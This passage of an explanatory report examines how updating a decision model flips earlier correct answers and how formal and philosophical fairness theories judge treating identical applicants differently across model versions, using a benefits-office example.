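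If the office only wanted as many correct records as possible, it would overwrite the refusal. If it gave losing a correct decision twice the weight of gaining one, it would overwrite only if the probability were above 67%, so it would keep the refusal.

Whether the office should overwrite a refusal depends on how well it knows the models' errors. In its comparison of 1,000 files, version 2 approved 70 that version 1 had refused, and it was right about 60 of them, or 86%. If the office knows that figure, it should overwrite the refusal even under the stricter standard. It needs a sample of files with known correct answers to calculate the figure.

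In one test by Träuble and colleagues, replacing every prediction produced an NFR of 0.37%. Their most cautious rule lowered this to 0.05%, while accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 95.2%. These rules apply to cases that already have a stored prediction, so they don't help with a new applicant unless the office also runs the old version on the new file.

### Predicting which answers an update will spoil

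An office could use the old model sparingly if it knew which new decisions were likely to be negative flips. Sheng and Lu tested whether signals available when a model answers can identify these flips. They studied the updates from Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated Llama 2 to 3 as a boundary case, because average accuracy rose by 29 percentage points and the old model gave few correct answers that the new one could get wrong. All the models were open-weight and had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

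The simplest signal is confidence, which is the probability of the model's chosen option for a multiple-choice question and the average log-probability of the tokens for longer answers. Sheng and Lu took the questions the old version had answered correctly and measured how well low confidence identified the negative flips. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen flip looks riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1. The table shows the range over the five main updates.

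| Test | Conditional NFR | AUROC, old version's confidence | AUROC, new version's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 25–29% | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 |
| GPQA (multiple choice, hard science) | 29–47% | 0.65–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3–24% | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5–55% | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | 0.44–0.64 | 0.42–0.80 |
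| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.79 |

The old version's confidence identifies negative flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but is close to chance on HumanEval, so the flips are not simply questions that the old version had barely got right. Sheng and Lu suggest that the form of the answer matters. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so the model's confidence in it captures most of the risk. A program can be fluent and probable token by token and still fail because of one line. In the boundary case, the relationship reversed on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.30, so the flips tended to be questions on which Llama 2 had been confident.

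Other signals compare the two versions. Likelihood drift measures how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new version than under the old one. Token divergence compares the two versions' next-token probabilities at each step. On MATH, adding either signal to the new version's confidence improved the ranking for three of the five updates, by 0.055 to 0.086. On HumanEval, likelihood drift also helped for three updates, but it worsened the ranking by 0.112 for Mistral. Combining several comparison signals rarely did better than using the best one.

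On MMLU-Pro, one measure of divergence between the versions' option probabilities detected negative flips with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 when Sheng and Lu tested only questions that the old version had got right, but between 0.67 and 0.77 when they included all the questions. In the first test, any changed answer was a negative flip, so detecting the change was enough. In the second, many changed answers were corrections or swaps of one error for another. The AUROC of the new version's confidence also fell, to between 0.59 and 0.63. The second test is closer to real use, because nobody knows beforehand which old answers were right.

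### Sending risky requests back to the old model

Selective fallback sends the requests with the highest estimated risk to the old model and leaves the rest to the new one. It repairs some negative flips but also undoes some positive flips. If the benefits office sent 100 of its 1,000 applications back to version 1 at random, it could expect to repair 4 of the 40 negative flips and undo 9 of the 90 positive ones. To repair as many negative flips as it undid positive ones, the office would need a risk estimate that selected negative flips at 2.25 times the rate of positive ones.

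Sheng and Lu tried sending 10% of requests back to the old model in three cases, using a comparison signal to decide which ones. The answer counts can be calculated from their percentages.

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired | Correct new answers lost | Net change in accuracy | Repaired with new version's confidence as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 12 of 45 | 16 | −0.3 points | 18 of 45 |
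| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0.0 points | 4 of 26 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 points | 0 of 17 |

In all three cases the comparison signal caught far more flips than the 10% expected from random choice, but only one case produced a clear net gain. That gain was 1.8 points, or three more correct programs out of 164 problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, whereas an organisation would have to choose its signal before the update. They present the test as a proof of concept, and the gain is too small to recommend the method.

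The signal behind the gain also takes a lot of compute. It measures token divergence along the old version's answer, so the old version has to answer every request before the office knows which 10% to send back. Likelihood drift on the new version's answer takes less compute because the old version only has to score existing text. The new version's confidence takes the least, but in the Gemma case it caught none of the 17 flips.

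The signals also require access to both models' internal probabilities, which many API providers don't reveal. The token comparisons work only if both versions divide text into tokens the same way.

### Costs of keeping the old model

The methods differ in what an organisation has to store and run.

| Method | Old material needed after the update | Work for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter mixing | None, unless the developer wants to change α | One model |
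| Gated fusion | The whole old model | Both models |
| Reranking | The whole old model | The new model for each candidate, the old one to score them |
| Updating stored predictions | The stored predictions | The new model, on selected cases |
| Selective fallback | The whole old model | One or both models, depending on the signal |

Running two models doesn't necessarily double the waiting time. In the voice-assistant test, the old model scored candidates about five times as fast as the new one produced them, and the new model could produce all ten at once. But Cai and colleagues note that holding both models in memory raises hosting costs. These costs can grow with later updates. Cai and colleagues suggest keeping several recent versions and combining their scores, which would preserve more of the old behaviour but require the organisation to maintain a growing collection of models.

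An organisation that rents its models may not be able to keep the old one running. A customer who uses an old version for fallback or reranking loses protection against negative flips when the provider retires that version. Gated fusion also stops working without the old model, so the negative flips it had prevented would all return at once, perhaps long after the update that caused them. Pinning a version only postpones this. Parameter mixing avoids the problem, but the customer would need access to both models' parameters.

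Every method that uses the old model's judgment also keeps some of its errors. In the voice-assistant test, reranking prevented about 25 new mistakes per 1,000 requests but also blocked about 20 corrections. If version 1 of the benefits model often refused eligible self-employed applicants, a gate that relied on it too heavily would keep refusing them. Lai and colleagues warn that their method may carry over the old model's biases. A change in the law would make this worse. If the government raised the income limit for the benefit, version 1 would still apply the old limit, and sending an application back to it would turn a correct approval into a refusal.

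## Formal definitions of fairness between earlier and later cases

Assessing a complaint of unequal treatment requires comparing one person's decision with another's. The negative flip rate is unsuitable for this because it compares each decision with the correct answer. Computer scientists have proposed several other measures, most of them based on a definition that does not take time into account.

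### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly. Later researchers call this individual fairness. For any two people x and y, the condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives person x's probability of each possible outcome, and D measures how much two people's probabilities differ. The distance d(x, y) measures how different x and y are for the purpose of this decision, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D can be the gap between the two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other must have between 60% and 80%. At a distance of 0, their chances must be equal.

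The condition uses probabilities because a sharp threshold easily breaks it. If the benefits office approves every file that scores 0.50 or more, an applicant with 0.51 is certain to be approved and one with 0.49 is certain to be refused. Their probabilities of approval differ by 1, so the office breaches the condition unless the two applicants are as different as possible. A rule that raises the probability of approval gradually with the score could satisfy the condition, but the office would then decide borderline claims partly at random.

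An office that refused everybody would satisfy individual fairness, because the condition doesn't require any decision to be right. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the rule that minimizes the decision-maker's expected loss among all the rules that meet the condition.

### Two ways to add time

Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, extend this to decisions made one after another. They write the relevant facts about applicant t as c_t and the decision as x_t, an amount between 0 and 1, such as a share of the largest possible loan. They assume that every applicant prefers a higher amount.

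Fairness across time requires similar people to get similar decisions, whoever comes first. For every two applicants s and t,

|x_t − x_s| ≤ K × d(c_t, c_s)

where K sets how much decisions may differ for a given distance between people.

Fairness in hindsight requires only that nobody does worse than similar people who came earlier. For every applicant t and every earlier applicant s,

x_t ≥ x_s − K × d(c_t, c_s)

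Suppose K is 1, an earlier applicant got 0.6, and a later applicant is at a distance of 0.2 from the first. Under fairness across time, the later applicant must get between 0.4 and 0.8. Under fairness in hindsight, the later applicant must get at least 0.4 and could get the maximum. If the two applicants are identical, fairness across time requires exactly 0.6 and fairness in hindsight requires 0.6 or more.

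Under the weaker definition, an earlier applicant has no grounds for complaint if a similar applicant later gets more. Gupta and Kamble reason that a bank can treat a customer fairly based on the record at the time, even if it later gives a similar customer a more generous loan.

K can also grow with the time between two decisions, so that old decisions matter less. This loosens the comparison between people who differ somewhat, but not between identical people, because K times a distance of 0 is 0. If an office refused someone ten years ago, fairness across time would still require it to refuse an identical applicant today.

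### Why fairness across time makes early mistakes permanent

Gupta and Kamble give the example of a bank that enters a new market and knows only each applicant's age. It doesn't know whether younger or older borrowers default more often. The first applicant is 18, and the bank has to choose a loan amount.

In their model, the bank loses the whole loan x if the borrower defaults and otherwise earns interest of βx. If the chance of default is p, the expected profit is

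x × (β − p × (1 + β))

Suppose β is 0.2 and the bank lends the first applicant 0.5, half the maximum. The table shows what happens if 18-year-olds turn out to be good or bad borrowers.

| Default rate at 18 | Best loan | Profit from best loan | Profit from a loan of 0.5 | Shortfall per borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

Under fairness across time, the bank must lend 0.5 to every later 18-year-old. After 1,000 of them, it is 70 or 80 maximum-sized loans worse off than it could have been, and after 2,000 it is twice that. The bank will have learned long before then which default rate is true, but it isn't allowed to act on it. A different first loan wouldn't help, since no single amount is best at both default rates.

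Regret is the total difference between what the bank earns and what it would have earned with the best individually fair rule if it had known the facts from the start. Gupta and Kamble prove that under fairness across time, worst-case regret eventually grows at least in proportion to the number of decisions. The proof assumes that at least two possible states of the world each have a single best rule, and that these rules differ. For some kind of applicant, then, no first decision is best in both states. With some probability, that kind of applicant comes first, before the bank has any evidence, and the bank has to repeat its choice for later applicants of that kind.

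A bank that already knew the default rates wouldn't have this difficulty. It could apply the best fixed rule from the first day, and under either definition it couldn't do noticeably better in the long run. The choice between the definitions matters mainly to organisations that learn as they go, which are the ones that update their models.

### Cautious decisions first, generous ones later

Fairness in hindsight lets the bank raise its loans but never lower them. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, makes use of this in two phases:

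- While it is learning, the bank gives every applicant the same small loan, ε. After each one it works out how well every candidate explanation, such as "younger borrowers default more", fits the repayments so far.
- Once one explanation has fitted more than T times as well as each of the others, where T is the planned number of decisions, the bank treats it as true. From then on it uses the best individually fair rule under which everybody gets at least ε.

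This definition of fairness requires that no one be treated worse than a similar person who came earlier. A system can meet it by giving everyone the same decision value, ε, while it is learning, and then switching to a fixed rule that gives everyone at least ε.

Choosing ε is difficult. Few people default on tiny loans, so with a very small ε the bank may take a long time to find out who is risky. With a large ε, it learns faster but must keep lending that amount to people it knows will probably default.

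How quickly regret grows depends on M, which measures how fast loans become less informative as they get smaller. If small loans are as informative as large ones, M is 0, and regret grows no faster than log T. Otherwise the best choice of ε is about 1 ÷ T^(1/(M+1)), and regret grows no faster than T^(M/(M+1)) × log T. When M is 1, this limit is √T × log T, so a bank that planned for 1 million loans instead of 10,000 would have a limit about 15 times higher, while under fairness across time its regret would be about 100 times higher.

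Gupta and Kamble also prove that no method satisfying fairness in hindsight can do much better in the worst case. The requirement still increases losses, though. In one of their examples, a decision-maker without it could choose the maximum once, learn the truth from the result, and lose at most 1 in total.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The algorithm is given a finite list of explanations that includes the true one, and the number of decisions it will make. Applicants arrive at random from a population that never changes, and the costs and benefits of each decision stay the same. Organisations often retrain a model because its population has changed, as described in the first section. Gupta and Kamble leave changing conditions to future work.

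The algorithm also needs decisions that can vary in amount. A bank can lend a little, but the benefits office must either approve or refuse a claim. The office's most cautious policy would be to refuse everyone at first, but it would then learn nothing about eligibility unless it investigated the refused claims separately. Even at the bank, reliable borrowers who come early are worse off because they get only ε while the algorithm learns, and fairness in hindsight allows people just like them to get the maximum later.

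### Fairness at the time of decision

Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021) generalise this one-sided approach in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*. They take any rule that compares how people or groups fare, such as "students pay at most 90% of the adult price", and require each new decision to satisfy it when compared with every earlier decision.

In one example, an employer must pay men and women the same average salary for a role. Checking each year separately would let both averages rise and fall over time. Comparing all years in both directions would fix the average salary forever, because the average for women in 2022 would have to equal the average for men in 2020. Fairness at the time of decision requires each group's average salary to be at least the other group's average in any earlier year, so average salaries can rise but not fall.

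Under this requirement, a seller searching for the best price can only lower prices, because customers prefer lower ones, and it can't undo a cut that goes too far. To avoid overshooting, Salem and colleagues' method tests two nearby prices to see how revenue responds, then takes its next step from the more cautious of the two. If revenue follows a smooth curve with a clear peak, regret for one or two groups of customers grows at roughly √T, the best possible rate even without the fairness requirement. Salem and colleagues cite other work with weaker assumptions about the curve, where allowing movement in only one direction raises the rate from about T^(2/3) to T^(3/4).

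Applying the requirement to groups can hide reversals for individuals. The benefits office's update turns 70 refusals into approvals and 60 approvals into refusals, so total approvals rise by 10. The update would satisfy a rule that the approval rate must never fall, even though it refuses 60 applicants whose identical predecessors were approved.

### Forgetting the past or making up for it

Another way to let an organisation learn is to limit how far back people can compare themselves. Heidari and Krause (2018), in *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making*, require consistency only between decisions that are at most K places apart in the sequence. (K here is a number of decisions, not Gupta and Kamble's multiplier.) Within that window, two decisions may differ by no more than

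d(x_i, x_j) + γ

where γ is a fixed extra allowance. Heidari and Krause show that learning is impossible with an unlimited window. If every applicant is identical and the right answer for all of them is 1, a model that happens to start with 0 can never give any later applicant more than γ.

Their algorithm retrains the model as results come in. For each applicant, it adjusts the model's output just enough to be consistent with the last K decisions. Once the model has learned a good rule, the algorithm may need up to K ÷ γ further decisions before it can apply that rule without adjustment. With a window of 100 and an allowance of 0.1, the model that started with 0 would give the next 100 people 0.1, the 100 after them 0.2, and so on. The 901st person would be the first to get the correct answer of 1.

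Heidari and Krause tested this on crime data from 1,994 communities. Without the constraint, the retrained model was so unstable that some consecutive predictions would have broken the limit even with an allowance of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the constraint, accuracy remained comparable, but it fell as the window grew and fell more steeply as the allowance shrank.

For yes-or-no decisions, their guarantee covers only the probability of approval, so two identical applicants who each have a 50% chance can still get opposite decisions. The guarantee would also be of little use if the office applied it to scores and kept its approval threshold. An allowance of 0.05 would permit the score in the first section's example to fall from 0.53 to 0.48, even though that drop turned an approval into a refusal.

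Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, count past treatment instead of forgetting it. In their example, one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses over four semesters and another has taught 3.5. The university now has three more courses to assign. Their fairness score is

1 − (highest load − lowest load) ÷ total load

| Courses for first and second lecturer | Score for this semester alone | Score including the past |
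|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The equal split looks best for the semester but leaves the gap of five courses unchanged. Giving all three courses to the second lecturer does the most to even out the totals, although it looks worst for the semester. Torres and colleagues also propose a version in which each past semester counts for less than the one after it. Equal splits bring the score to 0.99 after 5 semesters if a past semester's weight halves every semester, and after 26 semesters if it falls by only a tenth each time.

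This approach suits people who face repeated decisions. The lecturer who did too much can do less next time. In the benefits office, the applicant version 1 wrongly refused and the identical applicant who applies after the update are different people, so favouring the second does not compensate the first. The office could apply the idea to groups, for instance by favouring self-employed applicants because version 1 had refused too many of them. But if it approved ineligible people to improve the group's total, it would make new mistakes and still leave the people it had wrongly refused without their money.

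### Flips and fairness breaches compared

The benefits office decided 1,000 applications under version 1. After the update, each of those applications is matched by an identical one from a new applicant. Approval is coded as 1 and refusal as 0. The distance between the two applications in each pair is 0, so fairness across time requires the same decision for both. Fairness in hindsight requires only that the later applicant be approved if the earlier one was.

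| Change from earlier to later applicant | Kind of flip | Pairs | Breaches fairness across time | Breaches fairness in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to refusal, both eligible | Negative | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Approval to refusal, both ineligible | Positive | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal to approval, both eligible | Positive | 60 | Yes | No |
| Refusal to approval, both ineligible | Negative | 10 | Yes | No |

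The update breaches fairness across time in all 130 changed pairs and fairness in hindsight in 60 of them. Half of those 60 are corrections, in which version 2 rightly refuses an ineligible person. Ten negative flips breach only fairness across time, because the new mistake benefits the later applicant. In another 60 pairs, both versions make the same mistake, so the update breaches neither definition.

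The office could respond in several ways, and no single one does best on every count.

| Policy for the later applicants | Wrong decisions | Negative flips | Breaches across time | Breaches in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep version 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use version 2 | 100 | 40 | 130 | 60 |
| Use version 2 without its 40 new mistakes | 60 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Approve whenever either version would | 100 | 10 | 70 | 0 |

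Backward-compatible training aims for the third policy, which has no negative flips but still breaches fairness in hindsight 30 times because it corrects mistaken approvals. The fourth policy never breaches fairness in hindsight but has 10 negative flips. It makes as many mistakes as version 2 alone, with 30 fewer wrong refusals and 30 more wrong approvals.

Avoiding negative flips and treating people alike over time are therefore different aims, and they can conflict. Only the first policy achieves both, and it corrects none of the old model's mistakes. Focal distillation, described earlier, puts more weight on matching the old model's correct decisions than on matching its mistakes. Fairness across time doesn't justify the extra weight, because it protects mistaken decisions as much as correct ones. A developer who cared only about fairness across time would do better to train the new model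 to match all of the old model's decisions equally.

One practical advantage of the fairness definitions over the negative flip rate is that they can be applied without correct answers, so they can cover verdict shifts in discretionary cases, such as requests to the hardship fund. In Guo's main test, for instance, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 moved 95 of 183 papers from acceptance to rejection. If a conference had used the older version one year and the newer one the next, and had received the same 183 papers both years, it would have breached fairness in hindsight 95 times.

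### Who sets the similarity measure

The benefits example is easy because the forms are identical. When people differ, every definition above depends on the distance d, and somebody has to decide how different a freelance designer is from a salaried one with the same yearly income. Dwork and colleagues call justifying such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want it to reflect the truth where that is known and society's best approximation where it isn't. They expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they argue that it should be public. They note that credit scores already serve as such a measure in lending.

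Gupta and Kamble point out that some measure of similarity between people is always available, because an algorithm receives each person as a list of attributes. It is harder to decide which attributes should count and how much. Education, postcode or even taste in music can reveal membership of a protected group, so a measure that uses them may justify treating that group worse.

Comparing every pair of people by hand would be impractical. Dwork and colleagues suggest asking an expert panel about selected pairs and working out the rest. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* likewise assumes that the learning program can get comparisons for only a limited number of pairs, and defines fairness over chosen sets of comparisons.

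The eligibility rules narrow the choice of similarity measure for the benefits office. If the income limit is £20,000, applicants with £19,990 and £20,010 have nearly the same income, but only the first is eligible. Under a measure based on income alone, the office would count as unfair for applying the limit correctly. When rules determine the decision, the measure therefore has to place eligible and ineligible people far apart, however alike they are otherwise.

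The office also has an interest in the result. If it set the measure itself, it could count the date of application or the model version as a relevant difference. Every earlier applicant would then be at some distance from every later one, and the office could excuse any change of decision by making that distance large enough.

A public measure can change too, since Dwork and colleagues want it open to continual refinement. Suppose a regulator decides in March that irregular income makes self-employed applicants relevantly different from salaried ones. A self-employed applicant refused in April and a salaried applicant approved in February may be close under the old measure but far apart under the new one. Gupta and Kamble's formulas use a single fixed measure, so they don't specify which of the two should apply.

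### The ratchet towards leniency

Under fairness in hindsight, decisions about any kind of applicant can only become more generous, so no later version can be stricter than the most lenient one an organisation has used. When the office approves every applicant that either version would approve, it keeps the 30 mistaken approvals that version 2 would have corrected and adds version 2's 10 new ones. If each of the next five updates mistakenly approved another 10 kinds of applicant, the office would have to go on approving those 50 as well.

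The same thing happens with discretionary cases, where an early version may have been lenient without making a mistake. The requirement becomes unworkable when the number of approvals is limited. If the hardship fund can pay only 30 people and a new version ranks the requests differently, the fund can't approve the newly favoured requests and keep paying everyone who resembles a past recipient.

An organisation that can never withdraw a generous decision has a reason to be strict at the start. A bank would make its first loans small, and the benefits office could refuse eligible people until it trusted the model. A limited window such as Heidari and Krause's would let the organisation become stricter later, but it would also remove the protection for later applicants. If those applicants came in the same order as their earlier counterparts, each pair would be 1,000 decisions apart, so a window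 of 500 would miss all 130 changed pairs.

Fairness in hindsight also requires the people affected to agree on which decisions are more generous. Gupta and Kamble limit their definition to decisions such as loans, prices and jail terms, where people generally agree on which direction is better. A medical diagnosis has no such direction. In Hatherley's example, the updated system gives the second patient a different diagnosis, and either patient could be harmed, by a missed illness or by needless treatment. Fairness in hindsight therefore cannot be applied to these two patients, although fairness across time still can.

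## The argument that a version change treats people unequally

Suppose that the benefits office refuses a woman in May. She learns that in April it approved a man who had filled in an identical form, and that it updated its model in between. She can argue as follows:

1. A decider must treat two cases alike unless a relevant difference separates them.
2. Applicants with identical inputs are alike in every relevant respect.
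3. The model version in force on the day is not a relevant difference.
4. Both decisions are acts of one decider.
5. The update gave the two applicants different outcomes.

Therefore the office treated them unequally without justification. This conclusion follows if all five premises are true, but showing that the office wronged her requires a further step, and some of the objections below are really objections to that step.

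### Must a decider treat like cases alike?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of justice in 1974, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* applies his distinction to algorithms. Under noncomparative justice, people get what they are due regardless of what anyone else gets. Under comparative justice, what people are due depends on how they stand in relation to others. An eligible applicant is due the benefit even if nobody else applies, so her claim is noncomparative. A claim to one of the 30 places in the hardship fund is comparative, because it depends on who else needs the money.

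If the woman was eligible, she has a noncomparative complaint, which doesn't depend on how the man was treated. The comparison matters most when the person complaining got the right decision. In *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, Avraham and Statman (2013) imagine that Adam and Eve have the same record, but Adam gets the punishment they both deserve and Eve gets a lighter one. They ask whether Adam's punishment can be just. Someone who thinks just punishment depends only on what each person deserves would say Adam has no complaint. In the benefits office, 10 of the earlier applicants and 30 of the later ones are in Adam's position. The office rightly refused them but approved their identical counterparts by mistake.

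In *Consistency in Administrative Law*, Perry (2023) examines the maxim through a real dispute. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey were in prison for murder until it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence. Independent assessors set their compensation and reduced it because both men had long criminal records. One assessor deducted 10% from Robinson's award, while another deducted 25% from Hickey's, although Hickey's record was no worse. Hickey argued that like cases had been treated differently, but lost in every court that heard him.

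Perry considers three versions of the maxim:

- Under the strong version, the way a decider treated an earlier case is a decisive reason to treat a like case the same way.
- Under the moderate version, it is a reason that other reasons can outweigh.
- Under the weak version, it is such a reason only if the earlier decision was correct.

Perry rejects the strong and moderate versions because they give some support to repeating a mistake. Imprisoning Robinson, who was innocent, was no reason at all to imprison Hickey, who was also innocent. He accepts the weak version, which explains why it seems unfair when an immigration officer rightly rejects one visa application and then grants an identical one.

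For the benefits office, all 130 changed pairs are objectionable under the strong version, but only 40 are under the weak version. Those 40 are the negative flips, where the earlier decision was correct and the later one wasn't. The negative flip rate wasn't designed to measure fairness, but for identical applicants under a fixed rule it measures how often decisions breach Perry's principle.

The woman's argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. In 30 of the 40 pairs, the later applicant was eligible and can already complain that the office got her case wrong. In the other 10, the office wrongly approved the later applicant, and the earlier applicant, whom it rightly refused, has the complaint. Only these 10 earlier applicants have a complaint that depends entirely on the comparison. The 30 later applicants in Adam's position have no complaint under the weak version, because the earlier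 approval was the mistake.

### When the rules leave the decision open

A rule-determined case is one for which the governing rule permits only one decision. In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) argues that courts don't need the maxim that like cases should be treated alike in such cases, because the reasons that settle one case also settle any case like it. He thinks the maxim matters only where the reasons leave more than one decision open.

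His main example is sentencing. Suppose any sentence from 8 to 12 years is proportionate for a certain armed robbery. One court gives a robber 10 years, and a later court gives 12 years to somebody who committed a nearly identical robbery. Because 12 years is proportionate, the second robber can complain only that the other robber got 10. The same thing can happen when a court must choose between values that can't be ranked, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection, or apply a vague word such as "dishonest" to a borderline case. The hardship fund's "serious need" is vague in this way, so the maxim might matter for a verdict shift there.

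Marmor finds a little support for the maxim in such cases, because uniform decisions reassure people that the judge isn't prejudiced against them. But he argues that published reasons and appeals may do this better, and that a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. This argument is weaker for models, because two identical forms contain no difference to find, and the office can check for uniformity by running both through the same version. However, a model that is prejudiced against self-employed people can still refuse them uniformly.

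Uniform decisions also let people plan. Marmor points out that expectations deserve protection only if they are legitimate, which depends partly on what the institution already does. If the office has always told applicants that it updates its model, they can't easily claim that they expected the old version's answer. Predictability also has disadvantages, because courts sometimes learn by trying different answers to the same question, and people with different preferences may reasonably want different answers. He adds that such experiments are pointless unless somebody monitors the results. An office that replaces its model and never checks what happened to the people it refused can't defend the change as an experiment.

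Marmor concludes that there is no general answer to whether like cases should be treated alike. On this view, a change in the hardship fund's verdict isn't unfair merely because the verdict changed. The woman would have to point to something more, such as a promise of uniform treatment or a reason to suspect bias.

### Are identical inputs identical cases?

Perry counts two cases as alike if they share a fact pattern. Identical forms show that two applicants share one only if the form covers every fact relevant to the decision. If eligibility depends on income, residence and household size, and identical forms record these accurately, the two applicants are alike for the purpose of this decision.

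Predictions are a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes models that determine a present fact, such as who is holding a phone, from models that predict a future event, such as whether somebody will commit a crime. An answer about a present fact is either right or wrong, but a prediction that 10% of a certain kind of borrower will default is accurate if about 10 in 100 do. That share can change while the information on the borrowers' forms stays the same.

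Suppose 5 in 100 borrowers with a certain file defaulted before a recession and 12 in 100 do so now. A bank that approved such a file last year and refuses an identical one today may be responding to a real difference in risk, even though nothing in the file shows it. The same thing happens in Hatherley's example from the first section, where a celebrity's illness can lead many healthy but worried people to come in for a test, making the same recorded symptoms weaker evidence of disease.

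This defence applies only if the world changed and that change explains the new decision. One test is what the bank should have done last year if it had known the true default rate. If the rate was 5% last year and is 12% now, the bank should have approved the earlier borrower and should refuse the later one, so the cases differ. If the rate was 12% all along, the cases are alike and only the bank's knowledge has changed. A bank that retrained its model on the same data can't use the recession as a defence.

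A very small difference between two people can also change how they are treated. In *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022) apply a real risk-scoring tool from Ohio to two imaginary neighbours, Alex and Barbara, arrested for the same nonviolent crime. Both women get 2 points for being unemployed. Barbara gets a third point because she moved house within the past six months, while Alex moved a month earlier. Alex counts as low risk and goes home, while Barbara counts as medium risk and stays in custody.

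Bambauer and colleagues conclude that this isn't always unfair, because a small difference may help to predict what people will do. But their defence requires some difference between the two people. If their forms are identical and circumstances haven't changed, a version change doesn't create one. So the premise that the applicants are alike holds in the benefits example.

### Can better knowledge justify the difference?

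The version number has no bearing on what an applicant needs or deserves, but it may affect what the office has reason to believe, because a better model gives it better evidence about who is eligible. Perry notes that it is irrational to believe both that Johannesburg is the capital of South Africa and that it isn't at the same moment. But someone who believed it yesterday and no longer does has simply changed their mind. By the same reasoning, an office can approve in April and refuse in May without contradicting itself. This reasoning doesn't apply to two of its branches that run different versions on the same day.

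A later official can disagree with an earlier decision without knowing better, though. In Hickey's case, the House of Lords held that the second assessor was not bound to follow an award he considered mistaken, and Lord Bingham thought he wasn't even entitled to follow it. Perry disagrees, arguing that a later official should follow an earlier official's decision in a like case unless the later official is more likely to be right.

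Perry starts from the weak version of the maxim. If the two assessors were equally likely to be right about the deduction, the second had the same chance of making a correct decision whether or not he followed the first. But if the first was right, following him would make the decision both correct and fair, whereas if the second was right, departing from the first would make the decision correct but fairness would not be at issue. Perry compares this to choosing between two pinball machines with the same odds of winning, one of which gives an extra free turn. He concludes that the second assessor should have deducted 10%.

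The argument treats the earlier decision as evidence. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says a decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made are a good reason to think it correct. An old model's decision has some theoretical authority, and the office can measure how much.

Let C be the value of a correct decision and F the extra value of a fair one. When the two versions disagree, following the old one is better if

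p_old × (C + F) > p_new × C

where p_old and p_new are the chances that the old and new versions are right in such a case. In the benefits office, the versions disagree on 130 applications. Version 1 is right about 40 of them and version 2 about 90, so following version 1 on all of them would make sense only if F were more than 1.25 times C. Few people would value equal treatment more than getting the decision right, so the office should prefer version 2.

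Splitting the disagreements gives a different answer for some applicants. The table assumes that wrong refusals and wrong approvals are equally bad.

| Disagreement | Version 1 right | Version 2 right | Follow version 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 approves, version 2 refuses | 30 | 30 | F is more than 0 |
| Version 1 refuses, version 2 approves | 10 | 60 | F is more than 5 × C |

When version 2 would refuse somebody whom version 1 would have approved, the two are equally likely to be right, so by Perry's argument the office should approve, however little fairness is worth. When version 2 would approve somebody whom version 1 would have refused, version 2 is right six times out of seven, so the office should approve then too. The office should therefore approve whenever either version would. The previous section reached the same policy from fairness in hindsight, but here it follows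 from an even split in the test results. If version 2 had been right about 40 of the 60 new refusals, following version 1 on them would make sense only if F were greater than C.

Better knowledge can therefore justify a difference in treatment, but higher overall accuracy doesn't prove that the office knows better about a particular kind of applicant. Once the applicant had shown that the cases were alike, Perry would make the later official show that he was more likely to be right. An office could try to show this with test results for the kind of decision in dispute, but not with the vendor's claim that the new model is better on average.

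### Is there one decider?

Two banks can give identical applicants different answers without either treating anyone unequally. The woman's argument therefore holds only if the April and May decisions belong to the same decider. Perry states his weak version for a single decider, whom he addresses as "you", but applies it to two assessors. He can do this only if both assessors act for the same institution and that institution is responsible for treating people alike.

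In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a state should act on one coherent set of principles towards everybody, even though many officials act for it. He called this integrity. It explains what would be wrong with a law that banned abortion for women born in even years and allowed it for women born in odd years. Each half of the law might have supporters, but no principle could justify treating the two groups differently. An office that sent half its applicants to version 1 of a model and half to version 2, for no reason connected with the applicants, would be doing something similar.

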